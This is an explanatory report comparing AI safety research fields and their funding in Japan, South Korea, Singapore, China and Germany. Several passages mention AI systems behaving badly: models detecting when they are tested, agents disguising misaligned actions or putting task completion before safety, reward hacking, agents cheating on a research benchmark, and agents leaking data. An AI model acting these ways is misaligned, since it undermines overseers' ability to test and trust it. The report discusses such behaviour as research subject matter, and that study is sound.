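- tools for evaluating AI systems, mainly the safety of their output in Japanese
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research at AIST on the safety of robots that work alongside people, with guidelines and international standards
- preparations for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release, including work towards a dedicated test facility

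The fourth use could support research on catastrophic risk, especially if the tests cover weapons or attempts to escape human control. The others mostly help companies build or buy reliable products.

Supplementary budgets also suit equipment and contracts better than long-term jobs. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still considering how to provide stable funding, and it noted that sharing authority over J-AISI would require a change in the law. Until it has stable funding, the institute can't easily promise a young researcher ten years of work.

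It also depends heavily on borrowed staff. Its 2025 overview describes the secretariat as mainly people on secondment from companies and ministries, along with IPA employees. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend 13 more officials for one or two years. The Cabinet Office wanted three for administration, one for foreign relations, five for guidelines, data quality and certification, three for security and one for surveys of how people use AI. Officials on such short postings may return to their ministries soon after learning the subject.

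J-AISI was also recruiting researchers and engineers, but its status report lists a worldwide shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay as problems. In December 2025, a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to let the institute pay more than the civil service does.

With this small staff, J-AISI produced a good deal in fiscal 2025. It released an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025 and formed a task force of about ten companies to improve it. It also wrote its guides for companies and tested models jointly with institutes abroad. More than 30 organisations joined its working group on practical safety evaluation. J-AISI's July 2026 overview shows that it had replaced its six teams with three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. Its structure now has a place for researchers who test models, but the new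 organisation chart doesn't show how many J-AISI has hired.

### Are Koskinen's complaints fair?

Koskinen blames J-AISI's structure and staff for its failure to help the volunteer groups. Official documents support several of his claims, but he overstates some of them.

| Koskinen's claim | What the official documents show |
|---|---|
| J-AISI has a $56 million budget | The sum is right, but it is a one-off, and the government had already chosen its main uses |
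| Only industry partners can make use of the money | AIST, a national institute, also receives some |
| Many of its leaders are executives at large technology companies | The director is an executive at the insurer SOMPO, but two of her deputies work at IPA and NII |
| Much of the staff comes through government channels | True, although some secondees come from companies |
| It has published no evaluations of frontier models | The Cabinet Office agrees that J-AISI could not evaluate models by itself, but it has taken part in joint tests |

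Koskinen also says much of the staff is uninformed about AI safety and uninterested in it. He bases this on conversations with people at J-AISI and others who know it well, and the documents don't show whether he is right. His account of J-AISI's limited resources is better supported, because METI's January 2026 plan for the institute calls its staff and budget weak and its safety functions inadequate.

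Volunteer groups could still benefit from J-AISI without a grant programme. A non-profit able to test models might work as a subcontractor on some of the evaluations that the institute already buys from a Tokyo start-up. It would need a bank account, insurance, someone to handle the reporting and enough cash to keep running until it was paid. Most of Koskinen's groups have almost no money for staff, so they would need some private funding before they could compete for public contracts.

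Governments can also fund alignment research directly. The Cabinet Office's own paper describes the Alignment Project, which the British and Canadian institutes announced in July 2025 with a fund of about 3 billion yen. The project pays for research on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human values. J-AISI's supplementary money was nearly three times the size of that fund, and less than 4% of it would fill Koskinen's entire gap. Japan lacks such a fund more because of how the government chose to spend its money than because of how much it had.

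Koskinen credits J-AISI with making Japan a neutral party in international discussions, which he thinks could help the United States and China cooperate. That could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, but it would not create research jobs. He also says the institute's work with the volunteer groups is mostly limited to running events together.

### A conference moves to Oxford

The Technical AI Safety Conference grew out of the volunteer community in Tokyo, where AI Safety Tokyo hosted it in 2024 and 2025. When it moved to Oxford in 2026, Noeon Research co-hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford.

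Koskinen sees the move as both a success and a failure, because the conference was good enough for Noeon to interest Oxford in it, but Tokyo had no funded organisations that could keep it. He may be right, though he gives no financial accounts for the conference or record of the decision. Rogers, who started the conference, had already returned to Britain, and Oxford is much easier to reach for the many safety researchers in Britain.

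Venue fees were the one thing Japanese applicants could still get grants for in 2026, so paying for a hall was probably not the main problem. Somebody also has to choose the speakers, find sponsors, help with visas and answer hundreds of emails, and in Tokyo volunteers with other jobs did that work. A university programme with salaried staff can do it during the working week. The move may therefore show how a field can lose something it has already built because it lacks one or two paid organisers.

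Students in Tokyo lost a lot when the conference moved to Oxford. They could attend the first two conferences for the price of a train ticket and meet researchers from abroad who might later supervise or recommend them. Going to Oxford requires a long flight and either savings or a travel grant.

### Strategy or salaries?

A research engineer at the start-up working for J-AISI replied to Koskinen in August 2026. He agreed that Japan had a funding problem but thought it lacked something more basic, a field strategy. He meant choosing a part of AI safety research where the country can contribute something distinctive, connecting it to problems its government and companies already worry about, and building expertise there. He argued that money makes a difference only in countries with such a strategy. His examples were Singapore, which has concentrated on testing AI products, and South Korea,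 whose institute regularly evaluates domestic models.

The Cabinet Office's paper gives his criticism some support. It divides the world's approaches to AI safety into three types: building evaluation skills inside government, writing and enforcing laws, and relying on open tools and research communities. It recommends that Japan take the best parts of all three, which is ambitious for an institute with 31 staff. People whom the Cabinet Office consulted asked J-AISI to set priorities, and one concern was that Japan had no forum for deciding its position in international discussions. The Cabinet Office also concluded that J-AISI had not become a command centre for the national research institutes and mostly used their results.

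More public money could therefore just go to another set of guides unless the government decides what it wants to know. The engineer's proposed niche, technical work that helps governments verify and control AI systems, seems sensible because ministries can see why they would need it. His firm could also win contracts for such work, so he has a commercial interest in the advice, just as Koskinen has an interest in grants.

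The claim that money would change nothing is much less convincing for private grants. A foundation can pay a person in Tokyo to study reward hacking without a strategy from METI. Funders abroad supported many early researchers before their governments had any policy on AI safety. A national strategy would not have covered living expenses for the researchers who left after six months, either. The engineer himself observes that talented people are moving to the United States for better salaries, which is hard to reconcile with the view that money comes second.

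Strategy and funding also depend on each other. Someone has to write the strategy, talk to officials and explain the technical background, and Koskinen knows nobody who wants to spend months lobbying the Cabinet Office as a volunteer. One paid policy researcher could do more for a field strategy than another year of unpaid meetings.

### A Japanese fund for foreign grants

Koskinen proposes a non-profit that would collect money from foreign funders and distribute it in Japan. Volunteers are already preparing the paperwork. In his example, 20 people who each apply to five funders write 100 applications. If each person applied once to the non-profit, and the non-profit applied to five foreign funders, there would be 25.

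The proposal deals best with the practical obstacles. A Japanese organisation could accept a foreign grant and pay people in yen, which would help those with tax or banking problems. Applicants would no longer need to know every foreign funder, and the organisation's staff could help them improve vague plans before anyone abroad saw them. Visa rules might still prevent some foreign residents from doing paid research.

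Pooling applications is less certain to improve the odds of getting funded. Suppose every application has a one-in-ten chance of success. The 100 separate applications would bring in ten grants on average, and at least a few would almost certainly succeed. Five joint applications with the same chance would all fail 59% of the time. Each joint application would ask for far more money, so the average amount raised could be the same, but the community would run a greater risk of getting nothing. Pooling is an improvement only if funders trust the new organisation more than they trust individual applicants, or if it saves people enough time to justify the risk.

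Koskinen expects funders to trust it because its staff would know the applicants. But in a community of about 100 people, the staff would also be the applicants' friends and colleagues, and Koskinen's own group could receive grants. Funders will probably want it to include outsiders in choosing projects, publish its decisions, and bar anyone from voting on a grant to their own organisation.

His estimate of running costs also seems optimistic. He puts them at less than 2% of $2.1 million, or under $42,000, which is less than his own figure of $60,000 for one full-time employee. Volunteers would have to do some of the accounting and assessment, although the fund is meant to relieve them of work. Budgeting for one administrator might be more realistic, and would still leave about 97% of the money for grants.

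The fund would not create new money, and $2.1 million would pay for only about one year. Koskinen hopes to build a reserve later so that researchers have some job security. Without a reserve, the fund would have trouble attracting engineers from large Japanese firms, who stand to lose much more than a year's salary. At first, the fund could do more for people who have already arrived from overseas.

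A funder who doubts the full plan could begin by supporting a dozen independent researchers for another six months. At Koskinen's rate, this would cost about $360,000, less than his minimum budget. If most of them then produced work that won longer funding, the funder could fairly conclude that many of their predecessors had left for lack of money. If only one or two did, the earlier refusals by foreign funders would look more reasonable.

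## What do South Korea, Singapore, China and Germany show about the explanations?

Japan has nearly all the proposed obstacles, so studying Japan alone can't show which of them matter. Other countries have only some of them. China scores almost as badly as Japan on English but has leading AI companies. Singapore works in English but has no frontier lab of its own. Germans generally speak good English, but their academic careers are rigid. Korean is as remote from English as Japanese is, and large firms dominate South Korea's economy.

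Nobody seems to have counted paid researchers in these four countries as Koskinen did in Japan, so the size of the field there is harder to measure. The evidence is mostly papers, institutions and government budgets.

### Broad safety research in five countries

ETO's count of English-language articles on AI safety, broadly defined, is the closest thing to a common measure for comparing these countries. Between 2019 and 2024, China had 6,772 articles and Germany had 2,588. Japan ranked tenth with 931. South Korea and Singapore fell outside the top ten, so neither can have had more than 931.

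Germany's economy is only a little larger than Japan's, yet it produced nearly three times as many articles. Its output grew by 139% over the period, only slightly faster than Japan's 130%, so Germany must already have been far ahead in 2019. China's output grew by 365%.

The countries rank differently by number of highly cited articles. China had 916, Germany 264, Singapore 165 and South Korea 99, while Japan was not in the top ten. Singapore has about a twentieth of Japan's population, yet at least 17.7% of Singapore's safety articles were highly cited, compared with 10% worldwide, and Nanyang Technological University alone contributed to 75 of them. South Korea had at least twice as many highly cited articles per person as Japan.

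Singapore's figure may be partly due to ETO's counting method, which gives every author's country full credit for an article. A small country whose researchers often join large foreign teams scores much higher this way than under Hung's method, which splits the credit.

All these figures include much work unrelated to catastrophe. The engineering company Robert Bosch produced 93 of the German articles, and it presumably cares more about reliable cars and machines than about losing control of AI.

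### South Korea tests its own models

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. It planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Eight people initially came on loan from ETRI, and the institute aimed to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. At that size, it would be about as big as J-AISI was in April 2026, though South Korea has less than half Japan's population. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also gives the institute a legal basis, according to the OECD's entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

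The government funds the safety institute and has given it the regular job of testing domestic AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five groups of companies, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build these models. It set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Every six months the ministry evaluates the models and eliminates a team, and it plans to have two finalists by the first half of 2027. On the same cycle, the institute tests each competing model for safety as well as performance. The ministry therefore needs people who can do this testing for as long as the contest lasts. Japan's plan for Noetra, by contrast, calls for yearly performance reviews.

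By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that it had tested none before release, because South Korea has no law or procedure for getting early access. The ministry claimed that only South Korea had published a government evaluation of a commercial model like Kanana, made by the internet company Kakao, and that Japan and Singapore had published none. The claim holds only on a narrow definition, since the same article describes a British government report on an OpenAI model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in two out of ten attempts.

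Only part of this work concerns catastrophe. The Basic Act defines safety broadly, as protecting citizens from AI risks and preserving trust. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo (2025) that safety institutes were moving from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use. He also expected a sharp increase in funding for 2026, mainly for more testing. His institute spent six months with Singapore studying how AI agents leak data. The two countries ran 12 scenarios through separate test systems, and both found that an agent can complete a task flawlessly while leaking sensitive information.

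South Korea seems to have few researchers on catastrophic risk outside the institute. Nearly 200 people came to an alignment workshop in Seoul in July 2026, but the large machine-learning conference ICML was in the city then. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises about 20 contributions. Three are talks from Chinese institutions, and only Kim's is from a Korean one. The summary may leave some talks out, and Korean academics were involved, since the workshop's event page lists Kimin Lee of KAIST, a leading technical university, on the programme committee.

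The government also clearly showed interest that week, when the science ministry hosted the AI Safety Institute's two-day *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026). Its partners included Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk.

### Singapore invites the field in

Singapore's government hosts international meetings on AI safety research. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on research priorities, as its officials recount in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. It held a second meeting in May 2026. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for digital policy, ran the secretariat with the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

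The resulting agenda deals much more directly with catastrophic risk than J-AISI's guides for companies do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) groups the work into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are running and preparing society for failures. It has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. It says that abilities and behaviour that undermine control are already "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", partly because models can detect when they are being tested. AI developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works. The report calls for tests that stay valid when a model detects them and for ways to verify oversight carried out by AI.

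The contributors to the list of priorities give some idea of who works on these problems in Singapore, though the list itself provides no funding. They include about a dozen academics from the country's universities and four people connected with the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a community organisation. South Korea had two contributors, both from its safety institute, and Japan had one, from J-AISI. The contributor list exaggerates Singapore's lead because local people could attend most easily.

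In July 2026 FAR.AI chose Singapore for its first office outside the United States. It is working with IMDA to study how persuasive chatbots can be and with the national cyber agency to study the security of AI agents, and it already had research ties with Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). Even five researchers would be a large addition for Singapore, equivalent by population to about 100 in Japan.

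Koskinen thinks Japan could plausibly become Asia's largest AI safety hub, but FAR.AI's decision to open an office in Singapore suggests that Singapore has a head start. In the press release, an executive praised Singapore's institutions and its commitment to responsible AI, and mentioned long-standing relationships with its agencies. Organizations usually praise their hosts in such announcements. The executive didn't mention English, though an American non-profit almost certainly considered it.

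OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo (The Star, *OpenAI starts hiring in Singapore for second Asia office*, 2024). Two years later it chose Singapore for its first applied AI lab outside the United States, promising more than S$300 million ($235 million) and a staff of about 200 within a few years (Reuters, *OpenAI to Open First Applied AI Lab Outside US in Singapore*, 2026). The lab will adapt existing models for local customers rather than build new ones (eWeek, *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub*, 2026), so Singapore still has no frontier lab in the full sense.

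### Chinese papers on loss of control

Research in China has grown much faster than in Japan. Concordia AI's database had a couple of Chinese AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast's account of a visit. In spring 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety and 11 key research groups. The podcast's host guesses that the English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month.

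Some of the Chinese work addresses catastrophic risk directly. At the Seoul workshop, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University argued that the danger of loss of control comes from the combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade oversight. Changyi Li of Fudan University presented a system that automatically generates situations for testing AI agents. It uses ordinary code for the parts that must behave reliably and a language model for the story around them, then examines what an agent does in the situation. Models that looked safe under normal conditions often failed under pressure, and more capable ones sometimes failed more badly. In spring 2026, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described a wave of Chinese papers on agents that put finishing a task before safety or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate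 ones.

Companies' own employees do some of this research. Alibaba has written a specification of how its models should behave, with six principles and 43 guidelines, and revises it after expert reviews and public questionnaires. Its researcher Jiayu Shen said in Seoul that nobody had yet worked out how to check a model against the whole document. Wagner and Lindblad report in *AI Safety in China* that ByteDance has a new safety department and that DeepSeek is working on reward hacking by agents.

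Others work at universities and state-backed institutes. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a national working group on safety standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). In February 2025, several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

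But interest in catastrophic risk is far from universal in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that the country's leading labs treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and that its regulators are concerned mostly with content. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major think tank close to the state accepted in late 2025 that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

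Safety is also a smaller share of Chinese AI research than the totals suggest. About 25% of the world's AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had a Chinese author, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, but China's share of broad safety articles from 2019 to 2024 was 12%. The periods differ slightly, but safety's share of Chinese AI research seems to be about half the world average. The United States had 18% of AI articles and 21% of safety articles.

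China's lead over Japan is also smaller after adjusting for the size of China's economy, which is nearly five times Japan's. China produces about 650 safety papers a year, so an economy of Japan's size would produce about 140 at the same rate. Some of the work at Japanese universities and institutes would count towards that number, because Concordia's category includes jailbreaks and the robustness of large models. Japan probably still falls well short, since its 60 volunteers would each have to write more than two papers a year in their spare time to reach 140 on their own.

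### Germany has many articles but few known specialists

The Technical University of Munich contributed to 340 broad safety articles, more than a third of the number for all of Japan. There is much less evidence of German work on catastrophic risk, and most of it concerns individuals. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was special adviser to the chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for governments.

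Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen has built a test of whether AI agents can do AI research. It gives an agent an unfinished language model, a fixed amount of computing power and access to the web, then measures how good the resulting model is. An agent could cheat by downloading someone else's finished model, so a second system checks for this and gives no credit for it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all name automated AI research in their safety frameworks, because it could let AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise.

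These are good examples of relevant work, but two people are too few to show that Germany has a large field. None of the contributors to the Singapore Consensus listed a German university. Germany may be well ahead of Japan in research on catastrophic risk, or it may have the same shortage despite producing much more ordinary safety research.

### Five countries side by side

The table puts the proposed causes next to what is known about each field. The English ranks come from EF, the job tenure figures from Fujimoto, and most of the public worry figures from Pew. China's public worry figure comes from Ipsos, which asked a different question. "Movement" means effective altruism and the rationalist community, and a dash means there is no comparable evidence.

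| Country | English rank of 123 | Academic careers | Ten years or more with one employer | Movement | Frontier lab | More worried than excited | Who pays | Research on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 96th | rigid | 46.8% | weak | no | 28% | government; otherwise almost nobody | about 60 volunteers, 2.5 paid posts outside J-AISI |
| South Korea | 48th | – | 21.3% | weak | no | 16% | government | institute of about 30 planned, few others known |
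| Singapore | works in English | – | – | small | no | – | government, universities, FAR.AI | small, but large for its population |
| China | 86th | – | – | weak | at or near the frontier | low (83% excited) | companies, universities, state institutes | 50–60 papers a month, broadly defined |
| Germany | 4th | rigid | 39.2% | stronger | no | 29% | mainly public research money | unknown, some direct work |

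An obstacle is sufficient for a small field if every country that has the obstacle also has a small field. It is necessary if no country without the obstacle has a small field. One good counterexample can refute either claim, so even five countries can be informative. However, comparing them can't show how much an obstacle contributes. An obstacle might halve the number of researchers in Japan and still fail both tests because another country had overcome it with money or better organisation.

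The last column is the weakest part of the table because it mixes counts of volunteers, planned staff and papers, and the Chinese papers cover more than catastrophic risk. The causes are also hard to separate. Singapore differs from Japan in language, size, openness to foreigners and government policy, so its success can't be credited to any one of these.

Given those limits, long-term employment and the lack of a frontier lab look neither necessary nor sufficient. The language barrier, university rules, a weak movement and low public worry don't look sufficient either, but we can't tell from the table whether they are necessary.

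### Long jobs and missing labs

South Korea has large firms, as Japan does, but long-serving employees are less than half as common there. Staff at its biggest companies may stay much longer than the average employee. South Korea's field of research on catastrophic AI risk is apparently small too, so a field can stay small without long tenure across the economy.

Italian employees stay with their employers even longer than Japanese employees do, and Italy's economy is little more than half the size of Japan's, yet Italy had 1,047 articles on broad AI safety to Japan's 931. Long tenure alone therefore doesn't keep safety research in general small. It could still limit research on catastrophic risk, because an engineer is more likely to have to resign to study it.

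Singapore shows that a country can attract AI safety specialists without a frontier lab. China has leading labs and a substantial number of researchers working on loss of control, some of them at those labs. But safety's share of AI research in China is only about half the usual share, so having leading labs doesn't guarantee that a country gives safety much attention. They seem to help more by enlarging AI research as a whole and by employing a few safety researchers themselves.

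### English, professors and recruiters

China is the best evidence that language does not fully explain why the field stayed small in Japan. Its English scores are close to Japan's, yet its output of safety papers grew about 25-fold in three years. This may be partly because Chinese researchers found ways to follow the research without reading as much English. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and writes a report on it. A Japanese laboratory could quickly set up the same thing.

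The Chinese route would not remove every difficulty with English. China's thousands of AI researchers can discuss safety in their own language, and a newcomer in Beijing can find a local supervisor. In Japan, where the field is tiny, a newcomer depends more on conversations with foreigners, so English may matter most when a field is both small and new.

Japan partly copied its koza system from Germany's system of professorial chairs. Most German academics below the rank of professor still work on fixed-term contracts. Despite these rules, German researchers have produced nearly three times as many broad safety articles as Japanese researchers. The comparison can't show whether the rules discourage work on catastrophic risk in particular, because the size of that field in Germany is unknown.

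Effective altruism never became a large movement in China, so a weak movement is not enough to keep a field small either. China did benefit from the movement indirectly. The Cognitive Revolution found that presentations by Chinese researchers cited Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research as inspiration, and described many Chinese papers as closely resembling Western ones. All three organisations are Western non-profits that developed in or near the effective-altruist movement. Once they had published their methods, researchers elsewhere could adopt them without joining the movement. The movement's weakness in Japan is therefore a better explanation of why the field there started late than of why it is still small.

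### Worry and wages

The public seems more enthusiastic about AI in China and South Korea than in Japan, but research on loss of control has still grown in China. Public opinion may have little influence on this research, because companies and state institutes can assign staff to a problem that hardly anyone else worries about.

Funding fits the comparison better than any other explanation. Ministries, universities, internet companies or American non-profits pay for the work in all four countries, while most of Japan's researchers outside government do it unpaid. But the fit is partly a matter of definition, because a field with many paid researchers must have somebody paying them. The table would look much the same if the researchers had come first and the funding later.

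How a government spends its AI budget matters more than the budget's size. South Korea's AI budget for 2026 was 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025), but most of the country's visible safety work still takes place in one small institute. Singapore's officials began by working with foreign researchers on specific problems, and FAR.AI opened its office there only after building those relationships. This order suggests that a government can attract privately funded researchers by being a useful partner, without first creating a large grant programme.
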